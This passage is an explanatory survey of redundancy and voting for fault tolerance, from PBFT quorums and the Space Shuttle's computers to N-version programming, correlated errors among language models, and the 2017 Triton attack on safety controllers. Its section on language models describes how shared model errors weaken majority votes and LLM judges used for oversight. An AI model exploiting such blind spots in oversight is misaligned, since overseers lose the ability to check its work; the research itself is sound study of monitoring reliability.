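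*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes an earlier version of the system in which every copy must know the others' public keys to check their signatures. A copy counts as non-faulty only if it follows the algorithm and no attacker can forge its signature. So if an attacker steals a copy's private key, that copy counts as one of the f faulty copies the system can tolerate, even if its program still runs correctly. If one administrator's laptop holds all the private keys, a single theft can exceed that limit.

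Signatures reduce the number of copies needed only when there is a known limit on how long messages take. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* that agreement takes 3f + 1 copies, even with signatures, if the limit exists but is unknown, or if it starts to apply only at some unknown time. To see why three are not enough, suppose that messages between A and B are slow. A can't tell whether B is slow or corrupted and silent, so at some point it has to go ahead with C alone, and B has to do the same. If C is corrupted, it can sign one value for A and another for B, and both will have acted by the time A and B compare signatures.

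### Quorums that overlap

Many later systems for slow or unreliable networks rely on quorums. Of n copies, f may never respond, so a copy can't wait for more than n − f responses without risking getting stuck. With 3f + 1 copies, the quorum is 2f + 1.

Any two quorums of 2f + 1 copies, drawn from a total of 3f + 1, share at least (4f + 2) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 copies. At most f of these are corrupted, so at least one is sound. With four copies and one fault, a quorum is three copies, and any two quorums share at least two.

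A sound copy never endorses two different values for the same decision. If one quorum has endorsed "above", no quorum can endorse "below", because the sound copy they share would have had to endorse both. With three copies, a quorum could have only two members. A and C could then endorse "above" while B and C endorsed "below", and the only copy in both quorums would be the corrupted one. In general, two quorums of n − f copies share at least n − 2f, which is more than f only if n is more than 3f. Pease and colleagues found the same bound in a different way.

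Castro and Liskov's system uses this overlap to put requests in order. One copy, called the primary, numbers each request and sends the request and its number to the others, which tell all the copies that they accept the number. Once a copy has matching messages from a quorum, it announces that too. It carries out the request after a quorum has made this second announcement. The second round ensures that the request keeps its number if the copies later replace a primary that appears to have failed. The client that sent the request waits for f + 1 identical replies.

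An attacker who floods the network can stop the system from answering, but can't make it give conflicting answers. Castro and Liskov tested a file server built this way, with four and with seven copies. It ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary file servers without copies, which made Byzantine agreement look fast enough to be practical. Engineers have since used it in industrial control systems.

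A larger overlap may be necessary if the copies only store data and never communicate with one another. Malkhi and Reiter, in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, consider one client that writes a value to a quorum of servers and another that later reads from a different quorum. If the writer signs the value, a corrupted server can withhold it or return an old version, but can't invent a new one. One sound server in the overlap is then enough, because the reader takes the latest properly signed value. If the writer doesn't sign, the reader can trust a value only when f + 1 servers return it. Since up to f servers in the overlap may be corrupted, it must contain at least 2f + 1 servers to guarantee f + 1 sound ones. That takes at least 4f + 1 servers in total, or five to tolerate one fault.

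### Agreement on a wrong value

Agreement ensures that the uncorrupted copies all use the same value, but that value may be wrong. If an aircraft's only speed sensor is broken, four computers can run the algorithm correctly and agree on a meaningless speed. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend several input devices for important data. If each of four copies has its own sensor and they use the second-highest value on their agreed list, one corrupted reading can't push the result outside the range of the other three. This doesn't help if ice has blocked all four sensors. Goldberg and colleagues state that SIFT was not meant to handle faulty sensors or incorrect flight-control programs.

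Agreement among the copies also doesn't keep information secret. Castro and Liskov point out that a corrupted copy may leak information to an attacker, and the other copies can't undo the leak by outvoting that copy.

The guarantee also ends as soon as more than f copies are corrupted. Suppose there are four copies with a quorum of three, and C and D are both corrupted. They can endorse one value with A and a different value with B. Both values then have a valid quorum, so A and B act on conflicting decisions, and each has what looks like proof that its decision is right.

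The protection therefore depends on whether f is a realistic limit on the number of faulty copies. Castro and Liskov assumed in 1999 that copies fail independently. To make that plausible under attack, they recommended giving each copy different software, a different operating system, a different root password and a different administrator. In 2002 they acknowledged that their system still couldn't mask a common-mode fault, such as a software error that occurs in all the copies at once.

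Malkhi and Reiter instead account for correlated failures when counting copies. The system's designer lists the groups of servers that might fail together, such as all those in one building or all those running the same software, and chooses quorums that can withstand the failure of any one group. If an attacker who gets into one local network is likely to capture every server on it, the designer counts the whole network as a single copy.

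An attacker with enough time may also corrupt the copies one by one. Castro and Liskov's later system counters this by periodically recovering every copy, so the limit of f corrupted copies applies only within a window that can be as short as a few minutes.

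## The Space Shuttle's flight computers: voting at the actuator

SIFT's designers left it to others to turn several computers' outputs into one movement of a control surface. On the Space Shuttle, the vote took place at the actuator, where four computers each controlled a share of the hydraulic force on a surface. If one computer went wrong, the combined force controlled by the other three overpowered its share.

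The Shuttle couldn't fly without its computers. In conventional aircraft, cables and linkages connected the pilot's controls to the hydraulics, but on the Shuttle all these connections were electrical and ran through a computer (Tomayko, *Computers in Spaceflight*, 1988). The Shuttle carried five identical IBM computers of a type already used in military aircraft. Four of them ran the same program during launch, re-entry and landing. In orbit, where there was more time to react to a failure, they did different jobs.

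NASA originally wanted a system that could survive three computer failures, but settled for one that would work normally after the first failure and still bring the crew home after a second. Tomayko reports the projections behind the choice of four computers. Engineers expected computer failures to destroy a three-computer aircraft on three flights in a million, and a four-computer aircraft on four flights in a billion. These figures hold only if the computers fail independently.

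### Keeping the computers in step

*The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System* (Spector and Gifford, 1984) is an interview with the IBM engineers responsible for the software, who described two designs they had rejected.

In one design, each computer would have worked alone with its own sensors. Suppose that near the end of the climb to orbit, one computer calculates an altitude of 100.5 miles and another calculates 99.5. One commands the nose up and the other commands it down. The commands cancel out, so the Shuttle doesn't correct its course.

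In the other design, a single computer would have flown the Shuttle while the rest stood by. At critical moments the crew would have had about 0.4 seconds to replace a failed computer before losing control of the Shuttle, too little time for a person to react. An automatic switch would have been fast enough, but the engineers feared that a faulty computer might run the switching code by mistake and take control.

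The designers gave all four computers the same inputs and had them calculate the same outputs. One computer requested each sensor reading over a shared data line (a bus), and all four received the reply. Whenever the program took in data, sent out a command or moved to a new task, each computer sent the others a three-bit code and waited up to four milliseconds for theirs. If a computer's code was late or wrong, the others treated it as failed and stopped accepting its messages. The computers also exchanged a summary of their latest commands about six times a second, and three mismatches in a row counted as a failure.

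Identical inputs didn't guarantee identical results, because the computers could still be a few milliseconds apart. An urgent task might interrupt one computer just before it updated a number and another just after. The task would then use different numbers on the two computers, which could fall out of step even though both were working correctly. Protecting every shared number would have taken too much processing time, so IBM protected some and wrote a justification for leaving each of the others unprotected. The programmers had to reconsider these thousands of "alibis" whenever they changed the design.

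### A vote by hydraulic pressure

Each actuator that moved a control surface had four hydraulic channels, one for each computer, and their forces met at a heavy steel rod. If one computer sent a bad command, its channel pushed against the other three, which overpowered it. The surface still moved the right way, but with less force than usual.

*Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) describes how the actuator then removed a channel that opposed the others. It measured the pressure difference in each channel and bypassed any channel whose difference stayed above a threshold for long enough. This relieved the pressure and restored the other channels' full force. The actuator could do this again after a second failure, when two good channels opposed one bad one. With only two channels left, it bypassed neither, because the pressures did not show which was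 wrong. The two stayed deadlocked until someone reset one by hand.

This arrangement protected the Shuttle before anyone knew which computer had failed. Sklaroff points out that a computer could send wrong commands indefinitely without harming the flight, so the software that identified failures didn't have to be especially fast. According to Tomayko, moving the vote to the actuators also helped keep that software small. It took 5% or 6% of each computer's processing capacity.

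As with Schneider's wing flap, the same action decided the vote and enforced it. A corrupted computer could move the surface only through its own channel, which supplied a quarter of the force. If a computer failed, the crew could assign its bus to another computer. This kept the sensors on that bus in use but gave one computer half the control over the vehicle. The engineers were reluctant to use this option because, if that computer then failed, its two channels could oppose the other two with equal force.

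Explosive charges can't be partly fired, so the Shuttle used an electrical vote for them. Igniting the boosters on the launch pad took three matching commands, while releasing them in flight took only two. The difference fits the risks, since the Shuttle stays safely on the ground if its boosters don't ignite but is in serious danger if it can't drop them once they're spent.

### Who could switch a computer off

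A computer that lost the vote stopped communicating with the other three but kept running and sending commands as if it were the only one still working. Tony Macina of IBM told Spector and Gifford that no computer was ever allowed to turn itself or another computer off, which was the crew's job.

In Sklaroff's design, a computer that detected a fault in another sent a failure vote to that computer and to a panel in front of the crew. Two such votes switched on a failure signal and, if the crew had enabled the option, made the suspect computer stop transmitting. In the system that Tomayko describes, warning lights, sounds and screen messages announced the failure, and the crew then had to cut the computer's power themselves. Tomayko explains that this was left to people because automatic removal could shut down every computer if one software error affected them all.

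The procedure worked on the first test flight in which a Shuttle glided to a landing after release from a Boeing 747. A cracked solder joint in one computer opened and closed under acceleration, so good data came through mixed with errors. The other computers took about 0.4 seconds, or ten cycles of the flight-control program, to isolate the faulty computer. The crew switched it off and landed safely.

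With two computers left, comparing them could show that they disagreed but not which was right, so each computer had to test itself. Sklaroff estimated that the tests practical in flight would catch about 89% of critical faults in the central processor. Two computers are safer than one only if the system identifies the faulty one more than half the time. Sklaroff calculated that always removing the faulty computer would make the loss of the whole set 5.5 times less likely than removing it half the time.

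The computers did reject sensors automatically, and they could reject working ones even when there were four to compare. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* gives the example of the gyroscopes that measured how fast the Shuttle was turning. In orbit the Shuttle hardly turned, so a working gyroscope read close to zero and was hard to tell from one that had failed and was stuck at zero. If two of the four failed this way without being noticed, the software could later reject the two that still worked. The first fix prevented this, but it kept switching between signals, which added noise and wasted thruster fuel. The final solution was far more complex than the original scheme.

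### The fifth computer

Force-fighting couldn't help if a bug in the shared program made all four computers send the same wrong command. Chevers recalls in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that a review panel judged the lack of a backup an unnecessary risk. NASA therefore had another company, Rockwell, write a simpler program for the fifth computer that could handle launch, some emergencies and the return to Earth.

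The two programs had different authors and operating systems, but they also had much in common. Rockwell worked from a subset of the same requirements, both teams used the same programming language and compiler, and the fifth computer was the same model as the others. It also received data from the main system before launch and during the flight.

The backup tracked the flight by monitoring the main system's buses, but the actuators did not respond to its commands. An astronaut engaged it by pressing a red button on the hand controller, which disabled the main system. Procedures called for engaging the backup if the crew lost control, if several computers failed in succession, or if the four main computers split two against two.

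This button overrode all the voting. Pressing it without good reason would have replaced four computers in agreement with one that no other computer could outvote. The crew had about ten seconds to press it in time if the main system stopped sending commands, but only 0.4 seconds if the system swung the engines hard over shortly after lift-off, when air pressure on the vehicle was greatest. An early proposal would have made the switch automatic, but Tomayko writes that the planners dropped the idea because a software fault could trigger the switch too soon.

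The switch also had to give control to the right computer. According to the *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook*, each computer had an output switch, and the circuits identified the one holding the backup program by its switch being set to "backup". A correct decision by the crew would therefore work only if this second switch was also set correctly.

John Garman, who worked on the Shuttle's software at NASA, thought that adding the backup had probably done more harm than good. He told Tomayko that the backup took pressure off the main system's programmers, because the crew's safety no longer depended on their work alone, and that connecting two such different operating systems forced compromises in the main one. The first launch attempt, in 1981, gives this view some support. When the first computer was switched on about 30 hours before the attempt, a timing error put certain tasks on the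 wrong cycle, and as a result the backup couldn't receive some of the main system's data. The error had a 1 in 67 chance of occurring at each start-up and had almost no other effect. NASA postponed the launch, restarted the computers and launched the Shuttle two days later.

### STS-124: four sound computers and no majority

On 13 May 2008, the Shuttle's four main computers began to disagree while technicians were loading fuel for mission STS-124. According to NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, computer 4 disagreed with the other three, and three seconds later computer 2 also disagreed with all the others. Launch preparations stopped. While engineers were looking for the cause, computers 1 and 3 began to disagree with each other too, leaving all four computers in different states.

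The fault was in a unit that passed data to the computers over a bus, and the computers themselves were all working. A crack ran through one of the unit's diodes, a component that lets current flow in one direction. The two sides of the crack acted as a capacitor, which stores charge, and this weakened parts of the signal. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so some could still read a weak bit when others could not. Computer 4 had the least sensitive receiver and lost the signal first. As the crack widened, the others lost it too. This was a Byzantine fault with no attacker behind it. Driscoll notes in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that the bad messages came 25 times a second.

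The error-handling rules then made matters worse. As the IBM engineers explained in 1984, all four computers discarded a message if any of them received it with an error. If the error happened again and at least two computers detected it, they stopped using the device that had caused it. If only one computer detected it, they removed that computer. The first rule kept the data consistent, but the last one removed a computer even when the fault was in the sender. The rules would have cut off the data unit if the signal had failed suddenly for all four computers, but because it faded gradually, they could remove the computers one by one.

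A plain majority rule would have done little better. In the three-to-one split, it would have overruled computer 4, which was working correctly. After the second split, the largest group had only two of the four votes, so it was a majority only if computer 4 was excluded. After the last split, no two computers agreed, so counting matching outputs could not have produced a winner.

Four computers are enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault under the 3f + 1 bound, and NASA concludes that the Shuttle could have done so with correctly designed error handling. The computers could have relayed what they received, as in Lamport and colleagues' method, without excluding any computer for having a weaker receiver.

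Driscoll thinks switching to the fifth computer probably wouldn't have helped, and it received data from the same buses. There had been a warning many years earlier, when a technician in a laboratory fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a bus. The signal reflected back along the wire and formed a standing wave that was strong at two of the computers and weak at the other two, and the computers split two against two.

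Driscoll concludes more broadly that mechanisms for voting computers out are inherently dangerous, because a Byzantine fault can make them remove working computers. Driscoll considers it safer for a unit to remove only itself, as in the Boeing 777, where paired processors within a single unit check each other. The Shuttle's designers had ruled out self-removal because a shared bug could make every computer remove itself. Which danger is greater depends on whether computers are more likely to be wrongly voted out or to share a fault, and the Shuttle was exposed to both.

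### When one copy delivers the result

Most computer systems have no steel rod for the copies to push on. Often the copies vote among themselves, and then one of them sends the result to the user. *Distributed Voting for Security and Fault Tolerance* (Kwiat and Hardekopf, 2001), written at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, shows how an attacker can exploit that last step.

They call the usual method a *two-phase commit*. In the first phase, the copies exchange their results and each works out the majority. In the second, one copy from the majority commits the result, which means delivering it to the user. An attacker who controls that copy can wait for the others to finish a correct vote and then deliver a different result, and the user has no way to tell.

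The chance that a copy breaks by accident at exactly this moment is small enough for engineers to ignore, but an attacker can choose the moment. Corrupting one copy is enough, no matter how many took part in the vote. Any copy may be chosen to deliver the result, so the defender has to protect every copy as if the whole system depended on it.

Their remedy reverses the two phases, so that a copy commits first and the others vote afterwards. Between the copies and the user sits a simple *interface module* with a memory buffer and a timer. Hardekopf, Kwiat and Upadhyaya (2001), in *Secure and Fault-Tolerant Voting in Distributed Systems*, set out the procedure:

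1. Any copy may commit its result to the buffer, which starts the timer.
2. The other copies compare that result with their own. Those that disagree broadcast their results to one another.
3. If a majority supports a different result, a copy that has not yet committed overwrites the buffer, and the timer restarts.
4. When the timer runs out, the module sends the contents of the buffer to the user.

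Suppose A and B are sound, C is corrupted, and C commits a wrong answer first. A and B both object, and their answers match, so A replaces C's answer. C can't change it back, because the module accepts only one commit per copy in each round. If sound copies are the majority, at least one of them always has a commit left after the corrupted copies use theirs. Corrupted copies can still cause delay, because each new commit restarts the timer. That could matter in a system that has to react within 0.4 seconds.

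Another defence is for the user's program to collect all the answers and count them itself, as in Schneider's scheme. Hardekopf and colleagues object that this is too much work for the program when correct answers can differ slightly, as sensor readings do, and comparing them takes a complex calculation. In their method, the copies compare the answers, and the module only stores an answer, runs a timer and checks which copy is committing.

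The module still has to be trustworthy. Kwiat and Hardekopf concede that it might be seen as a single point of failure, but argue that it is much simpler than a copy and easier to isolate from attackers. They also assume that messages arrive within a known time and that every broadcast reaches all the copies. The module must be the user's only source of results, or a corrupted copy could bypass it.

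Hardekopf, Kwiat and Upadhyaya simulated the method with five processors, and it corrected wrong commits that would have gone straight to the user under two-phase commit. They also wrote a formal specification and proved from it that the method always finishes with the right answer if its assumptions hold. *A Decentralized Voting Algorithm for Increasing Dependability in Distributed Systems* describes a flaw in an earlier version that they found while writing the specification. In that version, a copy could commit while the others were still calculating, and the others could stop the timer by voting "not ready". If the sound copies finished one at a time, each might use up its only commit before the next was ready. A corrupted copy could then commit a wrong answer when too few sound copies could still commit to replace it. The final version has no "not ready" votes. Instead, the module ignores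 every commit made before a fixed time, by which all working copies should have their results.

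## Twenty-seven programs for one task: do separate copies fail separately?

The Shuttle's four main computers ran the same program, so one bug could make all four wrong at once. As a precaution, NASA had a second company write a different program for the fifth computer. *N-version programming* extends this precaution to every copy. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg. The signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

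The case for the method rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. If they do, three programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 produce a wrong majority on about three inputs in a million. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

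### The experiment

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had removed ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed.

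The students were told not to discuss the task with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same bugs from all of them.

They then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 yes-or-no results per input with those of a reference program. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. The average program failed 702 times.

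But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these inputs eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs would fail together if failures were independent. The probability that no program fails on a given input is the product of the 27 success rates. The probability that exactly one fails is the sum of each program's chance of failing while the other 26 succeed. Subtracting both from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail, which is about 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

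Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

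Voting still helped a great deal. The published failure counts imply that a vote of three programs failed on about 37 inputs in a million on average, compared with 702 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million. A vote of all 27 would have been right every time, because no more than eight programs ever failed on the same input.

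### What the defenders said

The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a casual classroom exercise with short programs, too little testing and no common development rules. Avižienis conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered the experiment. For his group at UCLA, six two-person teams had each written a flight-control program in a different language. The group found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 it removed before accepting the programs.

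In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The students had done their own testing before the 200 tests, which only checked that the programs were fit for the experiment. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the flight-control study had counted faults without reporting how often programs failed together. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults doesn't test independence. They thought the UCLA programs were probably less diverse than their own, because a 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms.

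Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. They counted a vote as failed whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed and no answer had a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it gives no output when it should. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but Joseph's distinction matters for a system like the Gothenburg signals, which can safely stop. It made no difference in this experiment, where the outcome was the same when Knight and Leveson repeated the vote on each yes-or-no result separately.

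The best evidence against Avižienis's conjecture came from a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. It used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. A single program failed on 0.6% of inputs and a vote among three programs failed on 0.02%, but the failures were again not independent.

Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics supposed. They concluded that the programs did not fail independently on this problem, so calculations that assumed independence could overestimate reliability. They did not conclude that N-version programming was useless.

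### Some inputs are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate. Among all the programmers who might take on a task, let θ(x) be the share whose program would fail on input x. Some inputs are easy, with θ(x) near zero, and others would make many of the programs fail.

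A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability p, the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs chosen separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If each condition applies half the time, each coin comes up tails 50% of the time overall, but both come up tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

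If each copy is wrong on input x with probability θ, a vote of three is wrong on x with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, the formula from triple modular redundancy. The vote's overall error rate depends heavily on how the errors are spread across inputs. In each row below, a single copy is wrong on 1% of inputs.

| Where the errors fall | Error of a vote of three | Error with very many copies |
|---|---|---|
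| All inputs, each copy wrong 1% of the time | 0.03% | close to 0 |
| 5% of inputs, each copy wrong 20% of the time | 0.52% | close to 0 |
| 2% of inputs, each copy wrong 50% of the time | 1% | 1% |
| 1.67% of inputs, each copy wrong 60% of the time | 1.08% | 1.67% |

In the third row, voting gains nothing because the vote, like a single copy, is no better than a coin toss on the hard inputs. In the last row, most copies are wrong on the hard inputs, and each extra copy makes the majority more likely to be wrong too. So knowing that copies are right 99% of the time isn't enough to know that a vote will help. A vote does help on average if no input makes more than half the copies fail and some inputs make at least one copy but fewer than half fail.

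Even mild unevenness across inputs means that a vote needs many more programs to meet a strict target. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with no input causing more than 10% of them to fail. A vote would need 17 programs to bring failures below one in a billion, while the independence formula gives five.

Confirming independence at such levels by testing is also practically impossible. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for ultra-reliable software. If two independent programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, they fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester would expect to wait more than a million years to see it.

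### How often language models share a mistake

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have made it easy to get many answers to one question or many programs from one specification. Models from different companies are trained on overlapping data by similar methods, so they may fail on the same inputs.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on the other, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same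 architecture or were more accurate.

A correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. Shared wrong answers take away that advantage. The figures don't show how often two models are both wrong on the same question, whether or not their answers match, which also affects the vote.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both aspects in one measure. They took the rate at which two models agree, subtracted the rate expected from independent models with the same accuracies, and divided by the largest possible difference. A score of zero means the two models agree only as often as independent models would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Errors in the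 answer key could explain some of this, because good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

The same similarity can affect a voting mechanism that uses a language model to judge free-text answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

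### What different kinds of copies add

A common way to express shared error is to convert N copies into a smaller number of independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the formula, in which ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two copies:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, eight copies count as 2.6 independent ones. But the formula can overstate the benefit of a majority vote. In the third row of the table above, ρ is 0.49 and three copies count as 1.5, yet the vote does no better than a single copy.

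Copies of one model with the same prompt give different answers only because the model picks its words partly at random. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth 1.10 independent ones. Voting among such copies still protects against a failing chip, but hardly at all against a weakness in the model itself.

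Programming tasks leave somewhat more room for improvement. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. Voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, and voting among five achieved 24%.

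Giving the copies different prompts adds little. Nogueira and colleagues asked for a solution directly, with step-by-step reasoning, or with an unconventional approach. Groups of three programs written with the same kind of prompt achieved 41% of the possible gain, and groups with mixed prompts achieved 44%. Both kinds of group could mix models, so the comparison measures what varying the prompt added, not how well differently prompted copies of one model would do. *Model Capability Dominates* describes a test of one model on competition mathematics, in which some copies were told to try small cases first and others to work backwards. The different strategies did not improve results as much as hoped, and the ability of the underlying model mattered far more.

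Using different models helps more, but their failures are still far from independent. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, three programs achieved 44% of the possible gain when they came from different models, up from 27% when they came from the same one. The best pairing of models reached 59%, so the choice of models matters. Unlike in the multiple-choice studies, stronger models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple errors that weaker models shared.

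On the numerical estimates, the correlation fell from 0.906 within a model to 0.591 between models. At the lower correlation, 30 answers count as 1.65 independent answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families counted as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes.

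A vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Shared errors probably explain only part of the gap, since the vote also gave weak models the same weight as strong ones. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found no combination that beat their best model. But relying on the best model requires knowing which one it is, and offers no protection if somebody deliberately corrupts it.

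Shared errors also affect the choice of quorum. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of correlated errors to the votes of 28 AI models on four tasks. Shared errors leave some risk of a wrong decision however large the committee is. When wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse, the best quorum may differ from the one that would be best if errors were independent.

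### The 1986 experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, using AI systems that write and test code. They gave the original specification to 23 models and asked each for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Those 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs, and 27 never failed.

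At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 inputs expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again in geometry. Many programs that needed the smallest circle containing three points instead calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be much larger. Programs written in different languages also failed together. Among such pairs in which both programs failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

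Ron and colleagues tried every possible vote of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote. They consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. But the published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. These inputs account for about 157 of the average program's 387 failures and nearly all of the average vote's 131, so voting eliminated only about a sixth of these shared failures but almost all of the others.

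A vote of all 48 programs would have been right on every input, because the 18 that made the mistake were well short of a majority. If 25 had made it, the vote would have been wrong on all 419 inputs. A bug shared by most of Ethereum's Holesky test network produced a wrong majority in a similar way in 2025.

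## Industrial controllers under attack: Triconex in 2017 and the Spire tests

A majority vote gives the wrong answer when most copies share a bug. An attacker can cause the same failure by changing all the copies at once. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia tried this on safety controllers that each took a vote among three processors.

The plant's ordinary controllers ran the process. Separate Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric, monitored it for dangerous conditions, such as high pressure, and could shut it down without waiting for a person. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how the three processors in each controller vote. They run the same logic, and each has one vote on the outputs in every cycle. If one processor's outputs differ from those of the other two, the controller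 treats it as faulty and takes it out of service.

This design handles a failing chip or a stray bit flip well. The output circuits near the controlled equipment also vote, so an outvoted processor can't move a valve.

### One channel to all three processors

Engineers sometimes have to change the safety logic, for example after rebuilding part of a plant. They write the new program on a workstation and send it to the controller, which runs it on all three processors. The processors need identical programs because otherwise their outputs would differ even when nothing was wrong. So anyone who takes over the workstation may be able to change all three copies in one step.

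Suppose an intruder installs a program that ignores high pressure. When the pressure rises, all three processors read it correctly, run the intruder's program and vote to keep the process going. Because the vote is unanimous, the controller does not remove any of them.

The update channel gives an attacker a third route, besides corrupting two copies (effort 2c) or the voting mechanism (effort v). If taking over the channel takes effort u, the attacker needs only the smallest of 2c, v and u. Adding processors makes the vote harder to win but doesn't change u, so nine processors that share one update channel are as easy to corrupt through it as three.

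Triconex controllers had a physical key switch to protect this channel. The controller permitted program changes with the key in the "program" position but not in the "run" position. An intruder working over the network couldn't turn the key, because it had to be turned at the controller itself.

At the Saudi plant, the key was in the "program" position during normal operation. E&E News reported in 2019 that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers staff had left this way. Alarms on the operators' screens showed that controllers were in program mode, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022). The operators dismissed these alarms because their procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) recommends using program mode only for legitimate changes.

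### The mismatch that stopped the plant

The intruders twice left signs of their presence. The first time was on 2 June 2017, when an early version of their malware accidentally shut down one safety controller, which stopped the refinery for a week. Schneider Electric's specialists ran tests on site and took the controller back to their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual. They attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network.

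On the evening of 4 August, safety controllers shut down the process again. Idaho National Laboratory counts six controllers, while E&E News mentions two emergency shutdown systems. The plant lost ten days of operation and about $938,000 in revenue. This time the investigators looked for intruders and found the malware, which became known as Triton. In 2022, US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian research institute with designing and deploying it.

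FireEye, a security company that investigated the incident, found that the controllers had shut down because the program code on their redundant processors failed a validation check. CircleID's *Triton cyberattack causes disruption to critical infrastructure* (2017) quotes this finding.

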